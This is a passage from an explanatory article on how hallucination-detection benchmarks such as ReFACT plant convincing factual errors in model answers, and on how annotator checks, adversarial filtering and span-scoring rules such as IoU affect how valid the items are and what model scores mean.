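2. It finds the other places where the answer mentions the same thing.
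3. It proposes a wrong replacement for each mention.
4. A program drops any "mentions" that are only stopwords, very common words such as "it" and "that".
5. An entailment classifier rejects replacements that mean the same as the original.
6. Optionally, the model writes several versions and keeps the most convincing one.

Here is a made-up answer to the question "Why does coffee keep you awake?"

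> Adenosine builds up in your brain the longer you stay awake, and it makes you sleepy. Caffeine has a similar shape, so it can block the receptors that adenosine would otherwise bind to.

Suppose the model replaces "adenosine" with "melatonin", a hormone many people take to help sleep. Both sentences become false, because melatonin follows the body's daily clock instead of building up with time awake, and caffeine doesn't work by blocking melatonin's receptors. But the answer still reads well, and a reader who has seen melatonin in a pharmacy may find it more convincing than the original.

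### Choosing the phrase

Wang and colleagues wanted the phrase to be a technical term that doesn't appear in the question and that people find hard to interpret accurately.

A swap is too easy to notice if the phrase it replaces appears in the question. Replacing "caffeine" with "nicotine" would give an answer that is no longer about coffee, which a reader could see without knowing any pharmacology. Replacing "brain" with "stomach" would also be too obvious, because most people know roughly where sleepiness comes from. Replacing "adenosine" would be harder to notice, because few people have any expectations about it.

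The phrase also has to matter to the explanation. Changing "a similar shape" to "a similar structure" would leave the sentence true and the explanation nearly unchanged.

The more specialized the term, the fewer people can check whether the altered answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues prefer technical terms but don't require them. In one of their examples, the phrase is "the air".

### Replacing every mention

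If the model changed only the first "adenosine", the altered answer would say that melatonin makes you sleepy and that caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine. A reader might wonder what adenosine has to do with it. The leftover mention would also reveal the correct phrase, which a model has to supply in the correction task.

A simple search would find both mentions of adenosine, but writers often use several names for one thing. Finding them all is called coreference resolution. One example in Wang and colleagues' prompt for this step is a short text that uses "Covid 19", "Corona" and "Sars Covid" interchangeably. If the key phrase is "Corona", the model should return the other two.

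An example in the replacement prompt changes several related names. An institute's English name, German name and abbreviation become "Mark Zuckerberg Institute", "Mark-Zuckerberg-Institut" and "MZI". Its founder becomes Mark Zuckerberg, and his company becomes Facebook. If the founder had kept his real name, readers might have wondered why he named his institute after someone else.

Pronouns don't need replacing, and the instructions tell the model to leave them out. Once "melatonin" replaces "adenosine", the "it" in "it makes you sleepy" refers to melatonin without any editing. But the second "it" in the answer about coffee means caffeine, so a program that replaced every "it" would write the nonsensical "so melatonin can block the receptors that melatonin would otherwise bind to". The stopword filter is a safeguard in case a pronoun gets onto the list anyway.

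Wang and colleagues write the whole operation as a function

t: S → S × P,

where S is the set of all texts and P records positions. For an answer a, t(a) = (a′, p), where a′ is the altered answer and p gives the start and end of each altered phrase. A negated answer has one altered sentence, but the answer about coffee has two altered phrases. A model has to mark both to locate the error completely.

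### A different meaning is not always a false one

A language model asked to replace a technical term may offer a synonym. For example, it might replace "adenosine" with "adenine riboside", another name for the same molecule, which would leave the sentence true. The entailment classifier is meant to catch such cases. It should reject the altered sentence q if q and the original sentence p entail each other (p ⇒ q and q ⇒ p), because they then mean the same thing.

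The filter works only if the classifier recognizes the synonym. Most people would need a reference book to learn that adenine riboside is adenosine, and a small classifier may miss the match too. The filter is therefore probably least reliable for obscure terms, which the procedure tends to select.

Even a perfect synonym filter would leave a larger problem. Suppose the original sentence is "Hemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood."

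| Replacement for "oxygen" | Same meaning? | Is the new sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| O₂ | Yes | Yes |
| a gas | No, it is broader | Yes |
| carbon dioxide | No | Yes |
| cholesterol | No | No |

The filter removes only "O₂". A stricter filter, which kept a replacement only if it contradicted the original, should also remove "a gas". FACTOR, the earlier benchmark whose false sentences InstructGPT wrote, used this rule. But the sentences about carbon dioxide and cholesterol have the same form, so telling which one is false requires knowing that hemoglobin also carries some carbon dioxide, while other particles carry cholesterol.

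The classifier can thus show that a swap changed the meaning, but not that the new statement is false. In ReFACT, human annotators had to judge whether it was false, and they accepted 57% of the swaps in the final batch.

Sampling several versions gives the model more to choose from, but, as with negations, the most convincing version may be one that is still true, such as the sentence about carbon dioxide.

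### What a reader has to know

The replacement prompt tells Gemma to make the rewritten answer "coherent, convincing and false". Apart from the institute, its examples come from scientific answers, and catching the errors requires very different kinds of knowledge.

A technical phrase can be replaced with an invented one. One answer explains that we can feel someone else's pain because of mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when you do something and when you see another person do it. The example changes "mirror neurons" to "echo neurons", which is not an established term, and leaves the description of how the cells work unchanged. This tests recall of the name rather than understanding of the idea, so a reader who understands the idea but has forgotten the name could easily miss the error. A model might also flag "echo neurons" just because it has rarely seen those words together.

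The other invented term is "stabilitylines", which replaces "driplines", the limits beyond which an atomic nucleus has too many or too few neutrons to hold together. The original sentence uses the phrase "are called" to name these limits, so the swap makes a false claim about physicists' vocabulary. "Stabilitylines" is more plausible than "echo neurons" because physicists do speak of a line of stability, though they mean the band of stable nuclei well inside the driplines. The missing space may still reveal that the term is invented.

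One example exchanges two real terms, "two rotational poles" and "equator", in an answer about a long-exposure photograph of the night sky. In the original answer, the stars trace circles around a point above one of the Earth's two rotational poles, and this point is closer to the horizon the closer you are to the equator.

Both terms are familiar, and a reader can find the error by working out the geometry. The point's height above the horizon, in degrees, equals your latitude, so the point is on the horizon at the equator (0°) and directly overhead at the poles (90°). The altered answer reverses this. The example must change both phrases, because if the circles were centred above the equator, the point could hardly sink toward the horizon as you approached the equator. Coreference resolution alone wouldn't produce both changes, since "equator" is not another name for the poles.

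The last example swaps in a real rival claim, changing the most common way of transmitting COVID-19 from "the air" to "contaminated surfaces". People can catch the virus either way, so the altered sentence is false only because it says "most common". To spot the error, the reader has to know the evidence on how often each happens. In 2020 much public advice stressed disinfecting surfaces, so a model may have learned something close to the false claim from reputable sources.

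ReFACT labels all of these as entity replacements. If Gemma followed its examples, a model's score on swaps reflects a mix of memory for terms, reasoning ability and knowledge of evidence.

### Substitutes from a database or a document

Gemma generates the wrong phrase itself, so the makers have little control over how close it is to the right one. Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, used a large medical database, the Unified Medical Language System. They call their method knowledge base informed negations, although it swaps terms rather than adding "not". It identifies a medical concept in a claim and makes versions of the claim that name nearby concepts from the database instead. A language model ranks these versions by fluency, and an entailment classifier helps select one that contradicts the original.

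The database supplies plausible substitutes because a drug's neighbours are likely to be similar drugs. But similar drugs often have similar effects. If "Ibuprofen relieves pain" becomes "Naproxen relieves pain", the new claim is fluent and different, but still true. The classifier would have to reject it, which is difficult for the same reason as with hemoglobin.

Wright and colleagues trained fact-checking models on their false claims and automatically generated true ones. These models reached up to 90% of the performance of models trained on claims and evidence prepared by hand. This suggests that the swaps were mostly good enough for training, where a few wrong labels do limited harm, but in a test each wrong label causes a correct answer to be marked as an error.

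*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) instead takes substitutes from the source document. It tests faithfulness, so the tested model sees both a document and a summary that may misstate it. To plant an entity error, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaces an entity in the summary with another from the same document. In one example, a woman's last stage role changes from one in *My Fair Lady* to one in *Bless This House*. The substitute fits the subject because it was already in the document, and anyone can check against the document that it is wrong.

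The exchange of "poles" and "equator" in ReFACT's prompt uses the same trick within a single answer.

Bai and colleagues also planted entity errors by "compressing" phrases, or shortening them in a way that changes their meaning. In their example, "net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue". Suppose a company and its subsidiaries have net revenue of $10 million, of which $8 million is attributable to the parent company and the rest to outside investors in the subsidiaries. Shortening the true statement "Net revenue attributable to the parent company was $8 million" to "Net revenue was $8 million" makes it false.

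This kind of error is easy to overlook because a sentence usually stays true when you shorten a phrase in it. If a brown dog bit you, then a dog bit you. But a figure often applies only to the longer description, so dropping part of that description makes the sentence false. Bai and colleagues had a model check in two stages that each shortened phrase distorted the facts rather than just paraphrasing them.

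It is not always clear whether an edit creates an error. In another of their examples, "In France and Italy, he wrote his last work" becomes "In France, he wrote his last work." The shorter sentence is incomplete, but it is false only if "in France" means "only in France". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that models have trouble distinguishing a legitimate simplification from a missing fact.

Their training set has 15,660 examples, of which 1,998 contain entity errors. Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees checked 100 examples from the whole set and found five with a fault in the planted error or its label. In three of these, the document supported a sentence labelled false. The most common fault, found in 11 examples, was a mistake in a summary sentence that was supposed to be correct, which checking only the planted errors would have missed.

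GPT-4.1 strictly screened the examples for the separate test set and kept 519. People then checked 140 of them and found problems in two, both labelled as error-free. The set is cleaner, but it has only 21 entity errors, so one more correct answer raises a model's score on them by almost 5 percentage points.

### Telling the model what kind of error to make

The makers can also specify the kind of mistake rather than where the substitute comes from. Mishra, Asai and colleagues did this in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) to train FAVA, a model that finds and corrects errors. They noted that earlier entity-swapping methods often produced unrealistic edits, which strong models could easily recognize as artificial.

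ChatGPT and GPT-4 inserted six types of error into true passages, one type at a time:

- a wrong entity, such as an incorrect birth date;
- a wrong relation, such as "Messi acquired PSG" when the football club acquired him;
- a whole sentence that contradicts the evidence;
- a statement about something that doesn't exist;
- a subjective statement;
- an unverifiable statement.

The last two wouldn't be suitable for a test like ReFACT. One passage about a video game gains a sentence praising the game as a masterpiece, which is out of place in a factual text but can't be shown to be false.

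The distinction between a wrong entity and an invented one is relevant to ReFACT. Mishra and colleagues point out that a single reference is often enough to correct a wrong entity, whereas an invented one requires searching several sources, because the checker has to establish that no such thing exists. "Echo neurons" belongs to both types, since the term is invented but changing one phrase corrects the sentence.

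FAVA's training data consists of 35,074 passages, about 30,000 based on Wikipedia and 5,000 on questions with answers. ChatGPT first rewrote the Wikipedia passages in other genres, such as blog posts and text messages, so that FAVA would learn to handle different styles. In this step, ChatGPT could introduce unintended errors before any are planted. The Wikipedia passages ended up with an average of 3.1 planted errors.

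Mishra and colleagues inserted one type of error at a time because ChatGPT confused the types when it had to insert several at once. To compare the two approaches, they had people score 50 passages from 0 to 2 for validity (whether the errors followed the scheme of error types) and quality (whether they were realistic and different from the examples in the prompt). A score of 1 meant that at least half of the errors met the criterion, and 2 meant that all did. Inserting the types separately scored 1.66 for validity and 1.36 for quality, against 1.1 and 0.9 for inserting them together. These scores support inserting the types separately, but they don't measure how many of the altered statements were false.

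One of their examples shows how convincing a swap can be when it changes an ordinary word. The knapsack problem asks which items to pack for the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The altered text changes "value" to "weight", so the goal becomes packing as much weight as the limit allows. Computer scientists also study that problem, as a version of the subset-sum problem, but it isn't the general knapsack problem. Because the new goal makes sense, a reader has to remember the original one to notice the error.

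*Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the model more freedom. It used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to turn 21,525 true statements from 62 university textbooks into 21,494 false ones. The prompt tells the model to act as a senior professor who writes difficult exam questions. The model has to find the core concept in a statement, choose a strategy, write a false version that exposes a weak point in students' understanding, and explain the error.

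The suggested strategies include substituting one concept for another, reversing cause and effect, altering a detail, and changing when something happens. The model can also break a step in the reasoning or make a claim too broad or too narrow. Only concept substitution clearly resembles swapping a key phrase.

Their example from linear algebra involves no wrong term at all. To solve the equation Ax = b, where A is an invertible matrix, one multiplies both sides by its inverse A⁻¹:

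A⁻¹Ax = A⁻¹b, so x = A⁻¹b.

The altered version multiplies only the left side:

A⁻¹Ax = b, so x = b.

This is wrong unless Ab = b. Every symbol fits the topic and the definition of the inverse is still correct, so a reader has to follow the algebra to notice the error. Unlike "echo neurons", this is a mistake a student might make.

An error like the missing A⁻¹ is harder to mark than a swapped phrase because it affects each line that follows. That doesn't matter for Encyclo-K, where a model judges which of several statements are true or false and doesn't have to locate the error. In ReFACT, a model must locate and correct the error, so a phrase with clear boundaries is much more convenient.

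Liang and colleagues reviewed 200 of the false statements by hand and judged all of them to be false, though in five, DeepSeek-R1's explanation didn't match the error. A sample this size can't rule out a failure rate of about 1.5%, which would mean about 320 true statements labelled as false. They designed the method so that annotators wouldn't need to be subject experts, but it can take considerable expertise to recognize that a graduate-level statement is still true after an edit.

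## How can an error be hard to spot and still clearly wrong?

A good planted error gets past most readers, but nobody who knows the field would defend it. Both are hard to achieve together. The closer an altered statement is to the truth, the fewer people notice the change, but the more likely the statement is to be vague, defensible or simply true. Suppose someone wants to change the height in the sentence "Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high".

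| New height | Hard to notice? | Clearly false? |
|---|---|---|
| 884 metres | No | Yes |
| 8,848 metres | Yes | No, many books give this older figure |
| nearly 9 kilometres | Yes | No, it is true |
| 8,611 metres | Yes | Yes, this is the height of K2 |

Replacing Everest's height with K2's works because people may confuse the world's two highest mountains, even though their heights differ by 238 metres, far more than any uncertainty in the measurements. An error can therefore be both subtle and valid if it is easy to confuse with the truth but far from it. However, a language model asked to write something "convincing and false" may well change the height by only one metre instead.

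### Is "your RNA" false?

ReFACT's swap of "your DNA" for "your RNA" shows how difficult it can be to tell, because cells do make occasional mistakes in transcription, the process of copying stretches of DNA into RNA. *Evolutionary conservation of the fidelity of transcription* gives an error rate of about 4.7 per million bases (the letters of the genetic code) in human cells. For an RNA molecule 2,000 bases long, the chance of at least one error is

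1 − (1 − 4.7 × 10⁻⁶)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9%.

Most people would call that a "very small chance" of a copying mistake, so the altered sentence on its own is close to a correct statement about transcription. Knowing more biology can even make it seem more accurate, because the enzyme that makes RNA has an error rate more than 10,000 times higher than the enzyme that copies DNA (Carey, 2015, *RNA polymerase errors cause splicing defects*).

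The sentence doesn't support the answer's argument that people would have to cure cancer before they could live forever. Mistakes in DNA would support it, because a dividing cell passes them on and they can build up over a lifetime until they cause cancer. Mistakes in RNA don't, because they are transient, as *A Genetic Assay for Transcription Errors Reveals Multilayer Control* notes. The cell soon breaks down the faulty molecule and can make a new one from the unchanged DNA. The wording is also off, since human cells normally copy DNA into RNA and don't copy the RNA itself.

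A biologist reading the whole answer would probably object to "your RNA", so the item is probably valid. But a model that checks each sentence separately could reasonably accept it. The instructions for the judgment task encourage that kind of reading, because the model has to judge whether any part of the text is inaccurate.

### How people checked ReFACT's items

Wang and colleagues left such decisions to human annotators, who saw the question, the original answer and the altered answer. An item was valid if it met three criteria:

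- The altered answer is coherent and relevant to the question.
- It is factually incorrect relative to scientific consensus.
- The tags mark the altered text precisely.

These criteria don't measure whether a layperson would miss the error. Coherence helps, because an incoherent answer would make the error easy to notice, but subtlety depends mostly on the earlier steps, in which Gemma chooses a technical phrase and the most convincing version.

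In the final batch of 400 generated items, the annotators accepted 58% of the negations and 57% of the swaps. Wang and colleagues had already refined the prompts several times, so acceptance rates may have been lower in earlier batches. The rejected items were not necessarily true, since annotators could also reject an item for being incoherent or badly tagged. Without the human check, about four in ten items would have been unusable.

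The annotators often disagreed. On a random sample of 100 items that all three of them judged, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 72.56% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the annotators applied the guidelines consistently. But people who accept items at random also agree fairly often. If two annotators each accept 57% of items without reading them, they will both accept or both reject an item with probability

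0.57² + 0.43² ≈ 0.51.

Cohen's κ corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

κ ≈ (0.7256 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.44.

Wang and colleagues give only the raw percentage, so the κ of 0.44 is estimated from it. The estimate assumes that each annotator accepted about 57% of the shared items, but any rate between 40% and 60% would give nearly the same result. A κ of this size is usually considered moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that telling subtle confabulations from facts is partly subjective.

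With this much disagreement, it matters how many annotators had to accept an item. In September 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that three people judged every item and that they kept items at least two considered valid. In the March 2026 version, they refer instead to a "three-way annotator consensus protocol", which sounds like unanimity. But on the project's GitHub page they give the rule as "≥2/3 consensus", so the newer wording probably describes the same majority vote.

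A rough calculation shows what the choice of rule could mean. Suppose that each annotator is right about any item with probability a, whether or not the item is valid, and that their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.7256,

which gives a ≈ 0.84. A majority of three such annotators would be wrong about 7% of the time. To end up accepting 57 of every 100 items, they would have to start with about 58 valid ones.

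| Rule | Items kept per 100 generated | Invalid items among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three accept | 57 | about 3 (5%) |
| All three accept | 34 | about 0.2 (less than 1%) |

The real share of invalid items under the majority rule could easily exceed 5%, because annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A true statement that sounds false to one annotator will probably mislead others too, and they will then agree on the wrong verdict.

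Requiring all annotators to agree would make the collection much cleaner, but it would also discard about 40% of the valid items. A stricter validity check can therefore make the test easier, because the discarded items would probably include many of the subtlest errors, which annotators are more likely to disagree about.

### Why the items that models miss include so many bad ones

If a set of errors is too easy, its makers can make it harder by running a model on it and keeping only the items the model misses. This also raises the proportion of invalid items, those whose altered statements are still true. A good model will correctly accept most of these statements, but each acceptance counts as a miss, so the item is kept.

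Suppose that 5% of the items are invalid, and that a model flags 80% of the valid errors and 10% of the invalid ones. Out of all items, it misses

- 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 that are valid, and
- 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 that are invalid.

The invalid items then make up 0.045 / 0.235, or about 19%, of what is left, nearly four times their original share. In general, if e is the share of invalid items, d the share of valid errors that the model flags, and f the share of invalid ones that it flags, the new share is

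e(1 − f) / [e(1 − f) + (1 − e)(1 − d)].

As d approaches 1, the valid errors disappear from the missed items and the invalid ones remain. The problem therefore gets worse as models improve:

| Valid errors the model catches | Invalid share of the items it misses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% |

Requiring several models to miss an error has a similar effect. If three models each caught 80% of the valid errors, and their mistakes were independent, about 83% of the items that all three missed would be invalid. Real models miss many of the same errors, so the figure would be lower in practice, but still higher than with one model.

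*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines this effect in image recognition tests, whose makers often keep only the images that a set of models fails to label correctly. This filtering increases the share of images with wrong labels. The study varied how many models had to fail and how many attempts each model got, each on a different crop of the image. More attempts are likely to help a model match a correct label, because one crop may show the object more clearly, but a clearer view won't help it match a wrong one.

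Text collections show the same pattern. *SummEdits* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) examined AggreFact, an older collection of summaries labelled for whether each one agrees with its source article. GPT-4 judged 101 summaries inconsistent that had been labelled consistent. An annotator read GPT-4's explanations and found 80 of them at least partly correct, which meant those summaries were mislabelled. The paper estimates that at least 6% of the whole collection is mislabelled.

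People can therefore use a model's failures to decide which items to recheck. In the example with 5% invalid items, rechecking the 23.5% of items that the model missed would cover 90% of the invalid ones.

ReFACT has a milder form of the problem. Wang and colleagues did not discard the errors that a model caught, but Gemma favored convincing negations, which made failed ones more likely to be selected. This may be one reason why the annotators had to reject so many.

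### Filters that select for plausibility

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT write two false answers to each question, with the instructions given in a different way each time, and then choose between them. One question was about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative", and ChatGPT's false answer was "Labour Party", which is plausible but clearly wrong.

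To choose between the false answers, Li, Cheng and colleagues prompt ChatGPT to "select the best and correct answer", with worked examples that each pair a right answer with a false one. They expected ChatGPT to pick the more plausible candidate, since both should be false. But if one happens to be right, following the instructions means picking that one. The equivalent ReFACT prompt at least requires the chosen text to be factually incorrect.

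HaluEval has 30,000 items made in this way, covering questions, dialogues and summaries. The high agreement it reports between annotators (Fleiss's κ of 0.811) is for a separate set of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, in which people marked natural errors. Li, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the generated errors still need quality control.

ChatGPT classified only 63% of the question-answering items and 59% of the summaries correctly. Li, Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the false texts closely resemble the true ones. But ChatGPT's mistakes also depended on what counted as an error. Just over half of its mistakes on questions and dialogues, and 80% of those on summaries, involved hallucinations they describe as factually correct but in conflict with the context. This type may simply have been common, since these figures are shares of all mistakes, not failure rates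 for each type. Still, such an item can be a fair test of whether a model notices conflicts with the context but a bad test of whether it notices factual errors.

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used several models to judge how plausible each false answer was and to grade its difficulty. It took 10,000 questions and answers based on medical research abstracts and had Qwen2.5-14B write a false answer to each question. Three other models then chose whichever of the true and false answers seemed more accurate. A false answer counts as easy if it fools one of them, medium if it fools two, and hard if it fools all three. If it fools none, GPT-4o mini suggests how to make it less obvious, and Qwen writes a new version.

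An entailment classifier is supposed to make sure that the new answer H is wrong by comparing it with the true answer G. It scores how strongly each answer implies the other, and H passes if

min(score(H ⇒ G), score(G ⇒ H)) < 0.75.

Like ReFACT's filter for swaps, this check rejects paraphrases but can accept a different answer that is still true. Pandit and colleagues give "Penicillin kills bacteria" as an example of a hallucinated answer to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. The statement is true, but they count it because it leaves out essential details. Although a complete answer would imply the statement, the reverse doesn't hold, so one score is low and the item passes.

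Incomplete answers like this were the hardest to detect. Pandit and colleagues compared the categories using one model, which detected 54% of the incomplete answers and 77% of those that invented evidence or research methods. They conclude that models struggle with partial information. Another possible reason is that many of the incomplete answers contain nothing false.

The fallback procedure adds another risk. If Qwen repeatedly fails to produce an acceptable answer, the program keeps the attempt most similar to the true answer. That attempt may have been rejected because it meant the same as the true answer, so this rule could let in paraphrases that the classifier was supposed to remove.

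Pandit and colleagues also tested directly whether errors closer to the truth are harder to detect. They generated 50 false answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the groups that fooled models with those that didn't. The groups that fooled models were closer to the true answer:

| Measure | Fooled models | Did not fool models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning (cosine similarity) | 0.715 | 0.696 |
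| Overlap in wording (ROUGE-1) | 0.358 | 0.319 |

The differences are statistically significant but small, so closeness to the truth explains only a little of what makes an error hard to spot. This suggests that people who plant errors can make a false statement hard to reject without making it nearly true.

GPT-4o, which had no part in the grading, also scored lower as the difficulty level rose. Its F1 score, which combines how many false answers a model catches with how often the answers it flags are false, was 0.844 on easy items, 0.758 on medium ones and 0.625 on hard ones. The scores of the three models that did the grading dropped more between easy and hard items, by 0.33 to 0.35 compared with GPT-4o's 0.22. This is expected, because the hard items are by definition the ones those models had already missed.

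A lower score on hard items could mean that they are subtle or that their labels are wrong. When GPT-4o also received the research context behind the true answer, its F1 on hard items rose from 0.625 to 0.811. This is some evidence that the items are subtle, because the context would not have helped so much if the labels had mostly been arbitrary. But the context could also help GPT-4o recognize an incomplete answer, so the improvement doesn't show that the answers labelled as hallucinations are false.

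In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed convincing false claims to test systems that remove unreliable statements from a model's answers. They had GPT-5 nano rewrite true claims as mistakes that it might plausibly make itself. The model then judged whether it could have written each false claim. They kept the claim if the model judged that it could have, and otherwise the model tried again.

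This may produce errors that resemble the model's natural ones. But the filter checks only whether the model could have written a claim, not whether the claim is false. The model is given a reference text when it judges, so a rewritten claim that is still true should look very much like something it would write. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in their test with the new ones, and the systems' reliability fell well below its target. If some of the new claims were true, the systems would have been right to keep them, and their results would look worse than they should.

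### Asking for clear cases

The makers of SummEdits dealt with doubtful items by giving annotators a way to say that they were unsure. An annotator first checks a summary against its source document and rejects it if it has any flaws. GPT-3.5 then makes many small edits to the summary, and the same annotator gives each edited version one of three labels:

- **Consistent:** the summary still agrees with the document.
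- **Inconsistent:** the edit has introduced an error.
- **Borderline:** the edit has made the summary unclear, or the decision is subjective.

Laban and colleagues encouraged annotators to choose "borderline" whenever they were unsure about an edit, then discarded those items, about 6% of the total. They kept harmless edits, such as changing "delete" to "remove", which make up most of the 37% of items labelled consistent. A model therefore can't succeed by treating any sign of editing as an error.

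Agreement between annotators was already high with all three labels (average κ of 0.82), and it rose to 0.92 after Laban and colleagues removed every item that any annotator had called borderline. Some of this increase is automatic, because borderline items are also the ones people disagree about. The full collection may also be less clean than 0.92 suggests, because only 1,419 of the 6,348 items had more than one annotator. The rest stayed in if their only annotator felt sure.

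Removing doubtful items did not make the test easy. GPT-4 scored 82%, compared with about 91% for people, and most other models scored much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

Comparing SummEdits' κ of 0.92 directly with the estimate of 0.44 for ReFACT would be unfair. The SummEdits annotators could find the answer in a document, whereas ReFACT's had to know or look up the science in ten domains, and also judge coherence and tagging. But ReFACT's makers could have discarded doubtful items and still had enough, since they needed only about a tenth of the questions and answers they had collected.

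Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Search, but Scan*, wrote the two requirements into the prompt itself. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro plant errors in research papers for a test called ScholScan, with the instruction that the errors be "hard yet clearly identifiable by a professional reviewer". The prompt also has more specific rules to make this possible:

- Each error should involve several small edits, of at most 20 words each, in different paragraphs or on different pages.
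- The reader should preferably have to compare two parts of the paper, such as the methods and the results.
- The text of the paper must be enough to prove the error, without outside knowledge.
- No phrase should look obviously artificial.
- Gemini must explain how a reviewer could detect the error.

Suppose a paper's methods section states that the researchers excluded patients over 65, and someone alters the results section to report how well the treatment worked in patients over 70. Each statement is plausible on its own, and a reader who forgets the first will accept the second. But the contradiction is plain to anyone who compares them. Because the distance between the two statements makes the error hard to find, the altered statement doesn't have to be close to the truth.

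This method wouldn't work for ReFACT. A question and its answer total at most 1,000 characters, which leaves little room to separate two contradictory statements, and Wang and colleagues also wanted the altered answers to be free of contradictions. To be hard to spot, ReFACT's errors have to depend on knowledge of the subject that readers lack.

Even detailed rules did not ensure that Gemini produced good items. Ten experts checked 3,500 candidates, some with planted errors and others based on flaws that reviewers had found in rejected papers. Two experts judged each candidate independently, and a third settled disagreements. They discarded 1,700 and revised 1,541 of the remaining 1,800, so only 259 candidates, about 7%, were kept unchanged. Many revisions changed the explanation or the error's category, which can be wrong even if the error itself is sound.

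Laban and colleagues' experiments also suggest a way to tell hard items from unclear ones. In one, they gave GPT-4 the original summary along with the document and the edited version, and its accuracy rose from 82% to 89%, two points below people's. GPT-4 could compare the two versions, but it still had to judge whether each change mattered, because many of the edits were harmless. An item that a model misses without the original but catches with it is probably a valid error that was hard to notice. If the model still accepts the edited version when given both, a person should check whether that version is false.

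In ReFACT, comparing an altered answer with the original would not always show that the altered one is false. A biologist who saw both versions of the answer about immortality would probably immediately prefer "your DNA", but might still hesitate to call the sentence about "your RNA" false.

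## How well did models find, locate and correct the errors in ReFACT?

Wang and colleagues tested nine language models from 2024 and early 2025 on ReFACT: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, three of Meta's Llama models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. No one seems to have published ReFACT scores for newer models, and the project's GitHub page lists only models from the original nine. The scores therefore can't show how well current models would do, though even GPT-5 identified only 39% of the errors planted in whole research papers in *FLAWS* (2025).

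Wang and colleagues also draw general conclusions from the scores, for example that comparing two answers is harder for models than judging one, and that larger models have much the same problem as small ones. Their tables are detailed enough to check these conclusions, and some depend on how the scores were calculated.

### What the models had to do

In the judgment task, a model classifies a single answer, original or altered, as entirely correct or not. Each item supplies both versions, so half of the answers are false. In the comparative form, the model receives both versions at once, labeled A and B in random order, and selects the correct one. Guessing would be right half the time in either form.

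In the localization task, the prompt states that the answer contains an error, so the model only has to find it. The model must return the whole altered sentence for a negation, and the wrong phrase or phrases for a swap. The models attempt this for every altered answer, even those they judged true earlier.

The correction task covers only swaps. The prompt in the September 2025 version of the paper hides each wrong phrase and asks for a replacement. In the answer about immortality, the model would see a blank instead of "your RNA" in the claim that there is a very small chance that your RNA gets copied incorrectly, so it is filling a gap rather than correcting a mistake. In the March 2026 version, Wang and colleagues describe the wrong phrase as marked, which could mean that the model sees it.

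Wang and colleagues considered testing methods that retrieve evidence, such as FActScore, but left them out because they wanted to measure what a model can detect by itself.

### When does a marked phrase count as the right one?

To score localization, Wang and colleagues compare the set of characters that the model marks, s, with the set of characters in the correct span, g. They calculate the intersection over union,

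IoU = |s ∩ g| / |s ∪ g|,

which is the number of characters in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The model succeeds if the result is 0.5 or more.

The span "your RNA" has 8 characters, including the space. If a model marks only "RNA", the IoU is 3/8 = 0.375, which counts as a miss even though "RNA" is the only word that changed. If it marks "your RNA gets", the IoU is 8/13 ≈ 0.62, which counts as a success despite the irrelevant word. Marking a single word of a span is more likely to succeed when that word is long. In the item about the crab-eating frog, marking "disequilibrium" alone succeeds because it covers 14 of the 22 characters in "osmotic disequilibrium".

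In an experiment from October 2026, Belikova and Rykov measured how much the choice of rule matters. They used the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a collection in which several people marked the false passages in the same model outputs. For each of 154 texts, they treated one person's marking as a model's guess and scored it against two reference spans built from the other people's markings. The narrow span contained the characters that most of the others had marked, and the broad span contained every character that at least one of them had marked.

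| Scoring rule | Narrow reference | Broad reference |
|---|---|---|
| Identical boundaries | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Intersection over union | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Span Coverage F1 is Belikova and Rykov's own measure. It gives credit for a guess, however short, only if it lies entirely inside the reference span. For the same guesses, the broad reference raised this score and lowered the other two.

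The people in this experiment often agreed about where an error was but not about how much text to mark. When one person's marking lay wholly inside the broad reference, the average IoU was 0.503, almost exactly ReFACT's pass mark. ReFACT's rule would therefore probably reject many of these markings. For the answer about immortality, IoU and Span Coverage F1 even reward opposite mistakes:

| Text marked | IoU | ReFACT's result | Span Coverage F1 |
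|---|---|---|---|
| your RNA | 1.00 | Hit | 1 |
| RNA | 0.375 | Miss | 1 |
| R | 0.125 | Miss | 1 |
| your RNA gets | 0.62 | Hit | 0 |
| your RNA gets copied | 0.40 | Miss | 0 |

Span Coverage F1 can give full credit to a model that marks only one character of an error. When Belikova and Rykov kept only one character from each reference span, the score was still a perfect 1, while the average IoU was 0.03. They recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a measure that accounts for how much of the span a model found.

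Wang and colleagues report that 16.5% of items have several wrong phrases, which would be about a third of the swaps. In the made-up answer about coffee, "melatonin" appears twice. If the scoring program pools the characters of all the phrases, a model that marks only one "melatonin" scores 9/18 = 0.5 and passes. Wang and colleagues write that a model has to detect every instance to succeed, but a threshold of 0.5 doesn't enforce this.

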